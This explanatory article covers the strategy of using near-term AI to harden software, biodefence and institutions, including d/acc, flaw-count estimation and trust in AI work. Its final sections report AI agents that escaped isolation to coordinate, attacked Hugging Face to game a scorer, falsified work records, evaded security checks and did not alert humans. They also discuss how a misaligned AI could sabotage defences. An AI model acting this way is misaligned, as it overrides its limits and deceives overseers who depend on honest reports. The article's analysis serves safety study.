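# Using near-term AI to harden society before superintelligence

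## What the strategy is and where it came from

Hardening society before superintelligence is a proposed strategy for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want governments, companies and charities to use AI systems that are already useful to strengthen the world's defences before much stronger systems arrive. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Near-term AI, or pre-superintelligent AI, can do much skilled work, but people can still check its results.

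Hardening means making software, infrastructure, public health or institutions harder to attack and quicker to recover. Examples include repairing old code, testing sewage for new viruses and fitting better air filters in schools. Some of this work shrinks the attack surface, which is all the points where someone could attack a system or a society. The rest limits the damage after an attack succeeds.

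A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method or program for using it. A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw, but it protects only those who install it. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone, including attackers, can download, run and modify.

In December 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a task through many steps on their own) often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, said that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because "reliably" is a higher bar than "often", but agents can clearly complete longer tasks now. The Singapore Consensus,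 a July statement of research priorities, reported that new models had increased the number of known vulnerabilities in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and that open-weight models were 3 to 12 months behind the strongest ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). AI developers also use their own models throughout their organisations, including to build the next models and to oversee safety. Using AI for oversight already strains the definition of near-term AI, because people may struggle to verify oversight that is itself done by AI.

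### The argument and its conditions

Supporters argue that AI will become useful for defence before it becomes uncontrollable, giving people a period in which to use it. They also argue that defensive work done in this period will last, because once a programmer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the patch, a stronger AI cannot exploit that flaw either. They conclude that AI labour should go to defence first, and in particular before making AI more capable.

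Some defenses last longer than others. Air filters will work even against pathogens that nobody has designed yet. Software has to be repaired repeatedly, because it changes all the time and new code brings new flaws.

It is less certain that the interval will exist at all. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, said in a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the plan needs a period of at least six months or a year, and some way to notice that it is approaching. If AI instead went from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. Abilities could also arrive in an unlucky order. AI might become superb at AI research while remaining poor at everything else, in which case people would be moving quickly towards superintelligence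 without much help. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a specialised model that designs viruses might come before any model that understands medicine and society well enough to work out the countermeasures. Cotra replied that people should start early on whatever AI will be slowest to take over, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment.

Even if the interval before superintelligence is long enough, the strategy works only if people can trust the AI's work, the AI does it fast enough, and attackers do not gain more than defenders from the same AI.

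Trust matters for more than AI safety research. Wiblin suggested that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of its developers, would be a worse choice for making AI safe than for solving society's other problems. Cotra disagreed, because an AI that might one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon has a reason to do biodefence badly, and one that hopes to escape suspicion has a reason not to help people think more clearly. People could check everything the AI produces, but that slows the work. If they stop checking, they may give it the means to take over.

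Hardening may be too slow even with trustworthy AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says that it may eventually be possible to harden all critical computer infrastructure, but that AI will probably be able to attack it before AI has finished hardening it. Institutions may add to the delay, since they won't necessarily respond faster when AI progress speeds up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes this point about the automation of AI research.

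The condition about attackers is needed because the same tool often serves both sides. An AI that finds vulnerabilities helps whoever runs it, so the outcome depends heavily on whether defenders can deploy it before harmful uses spread. Defenders have a head start while they have a capability that attackers lack. Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in important software, is an attempt to use such a head start. If attackers had only open-weight models, the head start would roughly match the lag of 3 to 12 months. It would be shorter if attackers stole a stronger model or misused one through its ordinary service.

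### From differential development to d/acc

The idea of putting defence first is older than today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Nielsen (2024) traces the term, but not the concept, to that paper. Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban could be fatal for some technologies, such as self-replicating machines. But people have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over the order in which they arrive, so he proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.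 For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could get the means of attack, because by then it would be extremely hard to stop the spread.

Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence would reduce other risks, for instance by shortening the time between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it. Today's hardening strategy keeps his principle but treats superintelligence as the hazard, so the defences have to be ready before it arrives.

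Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) argued in *Differential technology development* that research funders and regulators should consider the principle. They cited low-emission technology as a precedent, since governments and others had advanced it ahead of dirtier alternatives. They suggested that a government could look across its whole portfolio of technologies, rather than judge each invention alone, and change their relative timing so that some reduce the risks of others.

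In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, published the essay *My techno-optimism*, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in favour of technology and free markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead it in the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential.

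"Differential" is Bostrom's principle of choosing among technologies, and "defence" is the basis for the choice. "Decentralisation" and "democracy" concern who holds the protective tools. Buterin thought too many plans for saving the world would give a small group extreme power and hope for the best. He also thought that easy defence makes free government easier to sustain. Switzerland can leave much of its power with its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. A state that can produce vaccines quickly has less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and a secure internet reduces the need to violate privacy to catch individual hackers.

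The essay divides defence into four fields. Two are physical: resilient infrastructure, which includes tools for living without long supply chains, and protection against disease. The other two concern information. Buterin distinguishes cyber defence, where people readily agree on who the attacker is, from "info defence" against scams and misinformation, where they often do not. He conceded that the word "defence" was a stretch for some of the social tools he included, since they mainly help well-meaning people to agree. He also conceded that none of this addressed superintelligent AI itself.

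In *d/acc* (January 2025), Buterin reviewed the idea and considered what would go wrong if any one of its parts were dropped. Without the preference for defence, power might be widely spread, but there would be a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in charge for good. Without decentralisation, the central authority can become a source of danger. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and anyone who secretly breaks the agreement to hold back gets ahead.

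### How d/acc differs from its neighbours

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) read the original essay as a synthesis of ideas that people often think conflict, and the essay borrows from two opposing camps. One is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose followers want technology, especially AI, to advance quickly and without restraint because they expect it to solve the world's problems. That definition comes from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper hostile to the movement, especially to its faith in markets. Buterin was friendlier and described d/acc as a more selective subspecies of e/acc. But he was wary, for example, of e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, because it seems to rest on the assumption that the dominant power will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

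The other camp wants a pause in the development of advanced AI. It argues that some AI-enabled attacks will be cheap to mount and infeasible to defend against, so more defensive work would not solve the problem. In 2023, Buterin objected to a pause partly because he thought d/acc would be more persuasive to AI developers, since it gives them something to build instead of only telling them to stop.

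By 2025 he had moved closer to the advocates of a pause. He was most persuaded by the criticism that superintelligence might be only about six years away, which would be too soon to rely on defensive technology alone, so somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous work. He proposed starting with legal liability. One version would make owners liable if an AI took over their equipment while carrying out a catastrophic act, which would give them a strong motive to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He returned to the subject in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control.

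Cotra sees hardening and a pause as compatible. She treats a pause as a matter of degree, measured by the share of the world's AI labour that goes into making more and better AI. By default that share is close to 100%, and a complete stop would bring it to zero. Anything in between frees AI labour for protective work, which is also what she thinks people should do during a pause. If going from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI would take one year by default, she would rather stretch it to ten or twenty years, in small steps, because a halt followed by a sudden restart could lead to a jump in capabilities.

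### Adaptation and resilience

AI governance researchers reached a similar position by asking what happens when control over AI models fails. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them from measures that reduce the harm those capabilities do, which it calls adaptation. It compares the two to cutting emissions and building flood defences in climate policy.

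They want more adaptation because control over models weakens as AI spreads. Training GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a regulator has to watch ever smaller developers, some of whom will release models without safeguards. Users can cheaply strip the safeguards from other models, and models can leak.

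Adaptation can act at three points. For example, a criminal might use AI to write deceptive emails that help them get into a company's files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details out of reach. Defence makes the emails less likely to succeed once they arrive, through staff training or limits on access to sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. None of these measures requires AI to do the protective work, so Bernardi and colleagues' case for hardening society would hold even if near-term AI turned out to be poor at defence.

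The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses a related term, societal resilience, which it defines as the capacity of a society's systems to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks and harms from general-purpose AI. In a cyberattack, for example, stronger login checks help systems resist, and dividing a network into separate parts helps them absorb the damage while essential services continue. Offline backups let them recover. Incident reports and incentives for better security help organisations adapt before the next attack.

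They found current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage, and there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI-related harm. Many of their examples come from older disasters unrelated to AI. The case for hardening therefore rests more on analogy and on how each measure is meant to work than on a record of results. Even so, the Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth pillar of AI safety research in July 2026, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions show prevention alone is not enough.

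### The AI companies' version

In her interview, Cotra says that the public AI safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have AI doing more of the safety work as it improves. Some plans are more explicit than others about a critical period in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. Cotra argues that during this period, society should redirect as much AI labour as it can from further AI research to protection. As she describes them, the companies' plans concern the safety of AI itself, but she would also use AI to patch software, defend against pandemics and improve collective decisions.

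Many people who worry about AI dismiss the plan because it relies on AI to solve a problem that AI creates. Cotra replies that this has often worked with other technologies. Cars helped criminals, but the police got cars too, and computers made both hacking and monitoring for hackers possible. People tend to imagine the dangers of a new technology in more detail than the responses it will allow. She grants that cars were never likely to transform everything within a year or two, and that the margin for error with AI is much narrower.

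She has two reasons for stressing the moment when AI automates AI research. First, perhaps only 12 months would remain after it by default, which favours projects that people can finish quickly. Second, AI that is good at AI research could help build better AI for biodefence or negotiation, where AI might otherwise lag. She does not recommend waiting until then to start. Her main doubt is whether the companies will make the switch under pressure from competitors, since they have made no quantitative commitment to it.

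## Estimating how much there is to harden

Whether near-term AI can harden enough of society in time depends partly on how much there is to harden. People can roughly count devices and buildings, but they can only estimate how many undiscovered flaws remain in software. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether defenders could ever find them all.

### Drawing up the inventory

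An inventory should record how many items there are and who can change each one. Code is the hardest to count because most of it is private, and the available figures cover only particular projects or collections. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, passed 40 million lines in early 2025, including comments and blank lines. The npm registry holds more than three million packages of reusable JavaScript code, but many are trivial or abandoned.

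The market research firm IoT Analytics estimated that between 18 and 19 billion connected devices, such as cameras, meters and industrial sensors, were in use in 2024. The estimate is rough and doesn't separate devices that still receive updates from those that never will. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls a vulnerability "immortal" if the vendor no longer maintains the product. Owners of a device with an immortal vulnerability can only replace it or shield it from attackers.

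For hardware, the processor designer Arm reports that its customers have shipped more than 300 billion chips, including those since thrown away. The number of different designs would be more useful, since one flawed design can affect millions of devices and software can't always fix the flaw.

Counts of buildings are better. A US government survey found 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, including schools, hospitals and offices but not homes or factories. Planning better air filtering would also require measuring how much clean air each building supplies. In 2001, Louise Taylor and colleagues listed 1,415 species known to cause disease in humans, including 217 viruses or prions (infectious proteins). Their list can't include pathogens that nobody has discovered or designed yet. Grouping pathogens by how they spread is more practical, because a filter that removes airborne particles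 works against many species.

Institutions are harder to assess than to count. The United States alone has about 90,000 local governments, but that count doesn't show how many could keep working through a cyberattack or an epidemic.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

The simplest method is to multiply the average number of bugs per line of code by the number of lines. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. For 40 million lines, that gives 120,000 to 800,000 bugs before review and 1,200 to 80,000 after it.

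Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) counted the vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, and found an average of 0.00657 per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the Linux kernel would have about 260. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the kernel, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Part of the gap may come from differences in what counts as a vulnerability and in how many versions of the kernel the total covers. The OpenBSD rate is also a minimum, because it includes only the flaws that people had reported by 2005.

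The rate also varied across the OpenBSD versions, from zero to 0.033 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between how much code a version changed and how many vulnerabilities it introduced. They had few versions to compare, so a relationship may exist, but multiplying the rate by lines of code gives an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

The second method comes from wildlife biology. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs: catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. With software, two teams search the same program independently. Suppose the first finds 200 flaws, the second finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team found 30 of the first team's 200, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the flaws, the total is 150 divided by 0.15, which is 1,000. The general formula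 is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two catches and m is the overlap. A slightly better version, which adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, gives 978. Together the teams have found 320 different flaws, so roughly two thirds remain.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. If the program had 1,000 easy flaws and another 2,000 that neither team could find, the teams would still find 200 and 150 flaws with 30 in common, and the formula would still give 1,000. The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests a program with random inputs while the other reads its code, they may find different kinds of flaw and have few in common.

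*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company AISLE, shows that some vulnerabilities can be much harder to find than others. It tested ten cheaper models on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI had already found in established open-source projects. When the models also had a short security briefing on the code, there were 21 vulnerabilities that every model found and 11 that no model found in forty runs altogether. The models' results alone would have given no sign that those 11 existed. The true range of difficulty is probably wider, since AI had already found all 95 once.

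Geer describes a partial remedy from a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta. Analysts can group flaws that are about equally hard to find and estimate the number in each group separately, provided that at least two searchers have found some of the same flaws in each group. The method can't estimate the size of a group in which nobody has found any flaws.

A variant called removal-capture doesn't require marking animals. If two hunts of equal effort catch 78 frogs and then 57, and the hunters keep what they catch, the original population was about 78² / (78 − 57), or 290. Patching removes flaws from software as the hunters remove frogs. If the second catch is nearly as large as the first, the estimate is very large. In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, an April 2026 article for the security company HackerOne, Aggarwal and Singh use this to argue that AI has shown flaws to be plentiful.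 In their example, an AI finds 800 flaws and then 720 more, which implies 8,000 in total. But they made up those numbers to illustrate the formula, so the example is not evidence about real software.

### Do flaws run out?

In 2014 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are dense or sparse. Fixing one makes a real difference if a program has six, but Dan Geer points out that it has no detectable effect if the program has 6,000. If vulnerabilities are dense, it would make more sense to harden the program in other ways, such as rewriting it or limiting what an attacker can reach through it.

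Ten years earlier, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had questioned whether the search for flaws did any measurable good. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users install patches late. Somebody who finds a flaw and keeps quiet does harm only if an attacker finds it too. In his model, disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

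where p is the chance that someone rediscovers the flaw, C_priv is the cost of secret attacks before publication, and C_pub is the cost of attacks after it. If secret attacks cost a quarter as much as public ones, p has to be above 80%.

Rediscovery is that likely only if few flaws remain. Rescorla therefore checked whether flaws were running out, which should make the rate of reports for any one release fall. He found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he studied. His data were consistent with a constant rate but did not establish one.

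Ozment and Schechter thought Rescorla's database recorded the age of flaws unreliably, so they searched OpenBSD's own records to find when each flaw had entered the code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already present at the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the flaws present at the start.

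Even so, the decline was slow. Of the old flaws that people found, half took more than two and a half years to discover. An earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), had estimated a faster decline from less data. Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how many people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline could reflect less searching. A later, longer study supports their finding. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine, and concluded that both had become more secure. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones did.

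Ablon and Bogart studied an unusual dataset of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that had no public patch at the time. Over half were still unknown to the public. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile in a typical year, under 1% over 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average. They concluded that vulnerabilities are either dense or very hard to find, and possibly both.

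The RAND data was a small sample from a single source. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains, it measured how often flaws became public. Critics of secret stockpiles worry more about how often hostile governments find the same flaws and keep them secret. The low rate also comes from a time when skilled people did most of the searching, each with their own methods.

AI has made rediscovery more common, at least for some flaws. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained that people running the same AI tools on the same code were sending duplicate reports. The project now requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. In Project Glasswing, recorded duplicates rose from two to about 1,650 in two months, according to VulnCheck's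 *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In Rescorla's model, a higher chance of rediscovery strengthens the case for disclosure.

Controlled tests gave more mixed results. Each of the ten models in HoF-Bench searched the code four times, and the best found 65 of the 95 flaws. One search by each of the four leading models found about 68 combined, because the models missed partly different flaws. Results were much worse on harder flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. In both tests, the researchers gave the models a large hint by telling them which files to examine, so models would probably find a smaller share of flaws if they had to search a whole program.

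Firefox is the best current test of whether all the flaws in a large program can be found. In April 2026, *The zero-days are numbered*, by the browser's developer Mozilla, announced fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found. An older model had previously led to fixes for 22. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. It said that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, and it argued that people had designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about each one.

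Six months later, Firefox still had many vulnerabilities. Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167, of which 108 were rated high in severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81. We can't tell from these numbers whether the total is falling, partly because Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug that it finds itself, where it used to group them (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). The successive AI searches also didn't involve equal effort, which removal-capture requires. Because the count rose from 22 flaws to 271, the method would estimate a negative total.

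A program that never changes must have a finite number of flaws, but nobody has shown that defenders can find nearly all of them in a program as large as Firefox. The duplicates suggest that each generation of tools soon finds the flaws that are easy for it, while the jump from 22 to 271 suggests that the next generation can then find many more. If today's best model finds few flaws, that is therefore weak evidence that a stronger one would find few.

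### New code adds new flaws

Programs do change, and AI speeds up both writing new code and repairing old code. Suppose a company removes 10% of its flaws each year while its code grows by 20%, with the new code as flawed as the old. After a year it has 10% more flaws. Mozilla also warns that as AI does more of the programming, code may become too complex for people to understand. Bugs could then grow more complex at least as fast as tools get better at finding them.

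AI agents need new kinds of software too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let AI assistants use other programs, for example to read files or manage business operations. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the cybersecurity firm Alt Security had found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built on MCP. One, in a tool from Amazon Web Services, let the researchers get past some identity checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a test account. Developers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the others had not yet been fixed.

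Noa Hen, co-founder of Alt Security, attributed the flaws mainly to how developers had used the protocol rather than to the protocol itself. This makes them harder to eliminate, because a single correction to the standard would not fix them. Hen said almost every company now has its own MCP server, the program that connects an assistant to the company's systems. None of these servers existed two years earlier, and each adds a separate item to the inventory.

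### Choosing what to harden first

Nobody can harden everything at once, so the order matters. A sensible way to rank targets is by how much harm an hour of work is likely to prevent. That depends on how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do to each system, how many systems it would reach, and how long the repair takes.

A component can have many more dependents, the programs or organisations that rely on it, than it appears to. If 50 packages use a component and 200 applications use each of those packages, a flaw in the component could reach 10,000 applications, and most of their developers may never have heard of the component. The Heartbleed flaw, which could leak private keys, was in OpenSSL, a cryptography library that Ablon and Bogart describe as used by millions of websites.

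However, a flaw in one critical system can matter more than a flaw shared by many smaller ones. If a flaw would cost each of 10,000 shops $10,000, the total is $100 million. A flaw in one dam's controls that could cost $500 million should be fixed first if an attack is equally likely and the repair takes equally long. Damage estimates on this scale are uncertain, so sorting targets into a few broad classes is safer than trusting an exact order.

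Past attacks are evidence of how likely a flaw is to be exploited. In July 2026, The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reported that attackers had used about 1.3% of the vulnerabilities found by AI, the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. A team that fixes flaws in the order they arrive will therefore spend most of its time on ones that attackers would have ignored. But the rate could rise if AI makes exploits easier to write, so a flaw in a critical system deserves attention even if nobody has exploited it yet.

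Teams also have to avoid starting with the flaws their tools find most easily, because that may do least for the code that the most other software depends on. In HoF-Bench, the best model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript code but only 28 of the 45 in C, an older language in which much basic internet software is written. The C projects in the test included OpenSSL and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

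### Measuring resilience outside software

Hospitals, emergency services and governments have no lines of code to multiply, so researchers have to use indirect measures. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a set of indicators for how well a country could withstand harm from advanced AI. They divide the indicators into three categories and apply them to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks:

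| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Population health and density; availability of weapons materials |
| Coping capacity: resources for the immediate response | Security professionals; share of users who install patches | Emergency plans; stocks of medicines and vaccines |
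| Adaptive capacity: policies that reduce risk over the longer term | Training of future specialists; security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; citizen preparedness |

An assessor can fill in the table with public statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement. The categories can help set priorities because they distinguish a heavily exposed but well-prepared country from an equally exposed one with no reserves. But Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity can overlap, and that nobody knows how much weight each indicator should have.

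They tried the framework on Australia using public data and decided not to calculate an overall score, mainly because they lacked a baseline. Without a definition of adequate resilience, or comparable results from other countries, they could not tell whether Australia's figures were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which show how a country compares with others but not whether it is safe. For biological risks they could use the detailed parts of the Global Health Security Index, but they found no cybersecurity index with similar detail. Much of the data was also out of date.

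The trial still produced a list of things to improve, including medical stockpiles, supply chains for health emergencies, screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and how well government agencies follow good cybersecurity practice. A government could start on these without an overall score, but it would need repeated measurements to know whether the country was becoming more resilient as a result.

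## Deciding which work an AI can be trusted with

An AI that repairs software or drafts an emergency plan must be capable enough to help and reliable enough not to spoil the result. These requirements conflict because a weak AI saves little work, while a strong one makes mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose an AI writes 200 patches a day and an engineer needs an hour to review each one. Ten engineers working eight hours can review 80. The other 120 wait or go out unreviewed, and a faster AI would only add to them. The amount of defensive work people can safely give to AI therefore depends on how quickly they can check it.

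### Ranking tasks by how easy they are to check

| Task | How to check the result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that code meets its specification | A program verifies every step | A specification that leaves out something important |
| Patch for a software flaw | Run tests, repeat the original attack and have an engineer read the change | Flaws that no test covers; code written only to pass the tests |
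| Ranked list of possible outbreaks | Laboratories test samples behind the highest-ranked signals | A real outbreak that the AI ranked low |
| Policy recommendation | Experts debate it, and years later events may show whether it worked | Better options that the AI never mentioned |

A proof checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so even an untrustworthy AI can be used to write proofs. When an AI ranks signals of possible disease outbreaks, people can check the top of the list but will rarely look at the rest. Suppose it ranks 1,000 signals and a health agency investigates only the first 20. If one of the other 980 is a real outbreak, testing 49 of them at random would give the agency only a 5% chance of finding it. Policy advice is even harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened under the option the government rejected.

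AI is also likely to be worse at the tasks near the bottom of the table. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI tends to do best where people can recognise success quickly. Developers can train a model on whether its code ran, which is hard to fake. For a policy paper, they mostly have to reward proposals that a reader likes, so the model may learn to write convincing papers rather than good ones. People therefore have the least reason to trust AI on the tasks that are hardest to check. Checking parts of a recommendation separately, such as its cost estimates and sources, reduces the problem, but somebody still has to judge whether the recommendation weighs the right considerations.

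### Could an AI withhold the defences that would stop it?

Omissions are harder to notice than errors. Cotra argued that a misaligned AI would have a reason to do defensive work badly. If so, it could leave out the most important part. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, started a discussion of this problem in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* by reposting Buterin's argument that defensive technology could stop the scenario's misaligned AI from wiping out humanity.

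Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that in the scenario all the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs would be working together. If one invention could block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He doubted that more AI companies would solve this, since the companies would all train their models with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo imagined more selective sabotage, in which the AI could run plenty of impressive defensive projects and omit, or do badly, only the ones that would stop it.

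Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought that an AI that held back good ideas would risk exposing itself. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the comparison would help.

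Kokotajlo answered that people would disagree about what an omission meant. He compared the AI to OpenAI. Many people don't want a few executives to hold unaccountable power, and outside experts could list the ten best reforms to prevent it. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was quite plausibly doing none of them, yet there was no consensus that this proved bad intentions. A company's employees would have the same difficulty agreeing about their AI. Some would conclude it was hostile, but too few to get it shut down.

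Lukas Finnveden, another participant, questioned the comparison. A few charities could not make OpenAI change course, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could. He thought a company had that kind of power over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI and wanted the defensive work done. He had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees did not.

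Much of the disagreement is therefore about how people would behave, and a company could improve its chances by deciding in advance what would count as suspicious. It could start by asking two panels of experts to list 50 projects each and counting how many appear on both lists. If the panels have 30 in common, an AI's list that shares about 30 with each panel's is no cause for alarm. If it shares only 15, and most of the projects it leaves out would restrict AI systems, the company should investigate. Even then, the AI might just be bad at this kind of planning. The comparison also can't show whether the AI left out an idea that no human had, or whether it carries out a good idea badly.

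Thane Ruthenis argued in the same discussion that even a proof wouldn't avoid these problems, because a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the proof checker or write something that people would predictably misunderstand. This is a much smaller risk with near-term AI, which is one reason to build such tools early.

### What AI agents did in the 2026 security tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

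The test required each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, but an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and most attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was growing fastest, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. That interest was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, while roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work.

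Some agents also falsified records of their work. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, all of them small experiments. When the agents reasoned in writing about tampering, it was always about fooling the scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the records. They also often reasoned about evading automated security checks, but rarely about hiding anything from people.

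The agents' failure to report the attack matters at least as much for defensive work. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Only three to six considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

The records were too long for people to read, so METR's investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often accepted the attacking agents' point of view. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, so the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is provisional.

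OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models' reasoning mostly described the targets as part of the exercise, so Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

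In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. When the company showed single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. Clearer signs that the targets were real did little to change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

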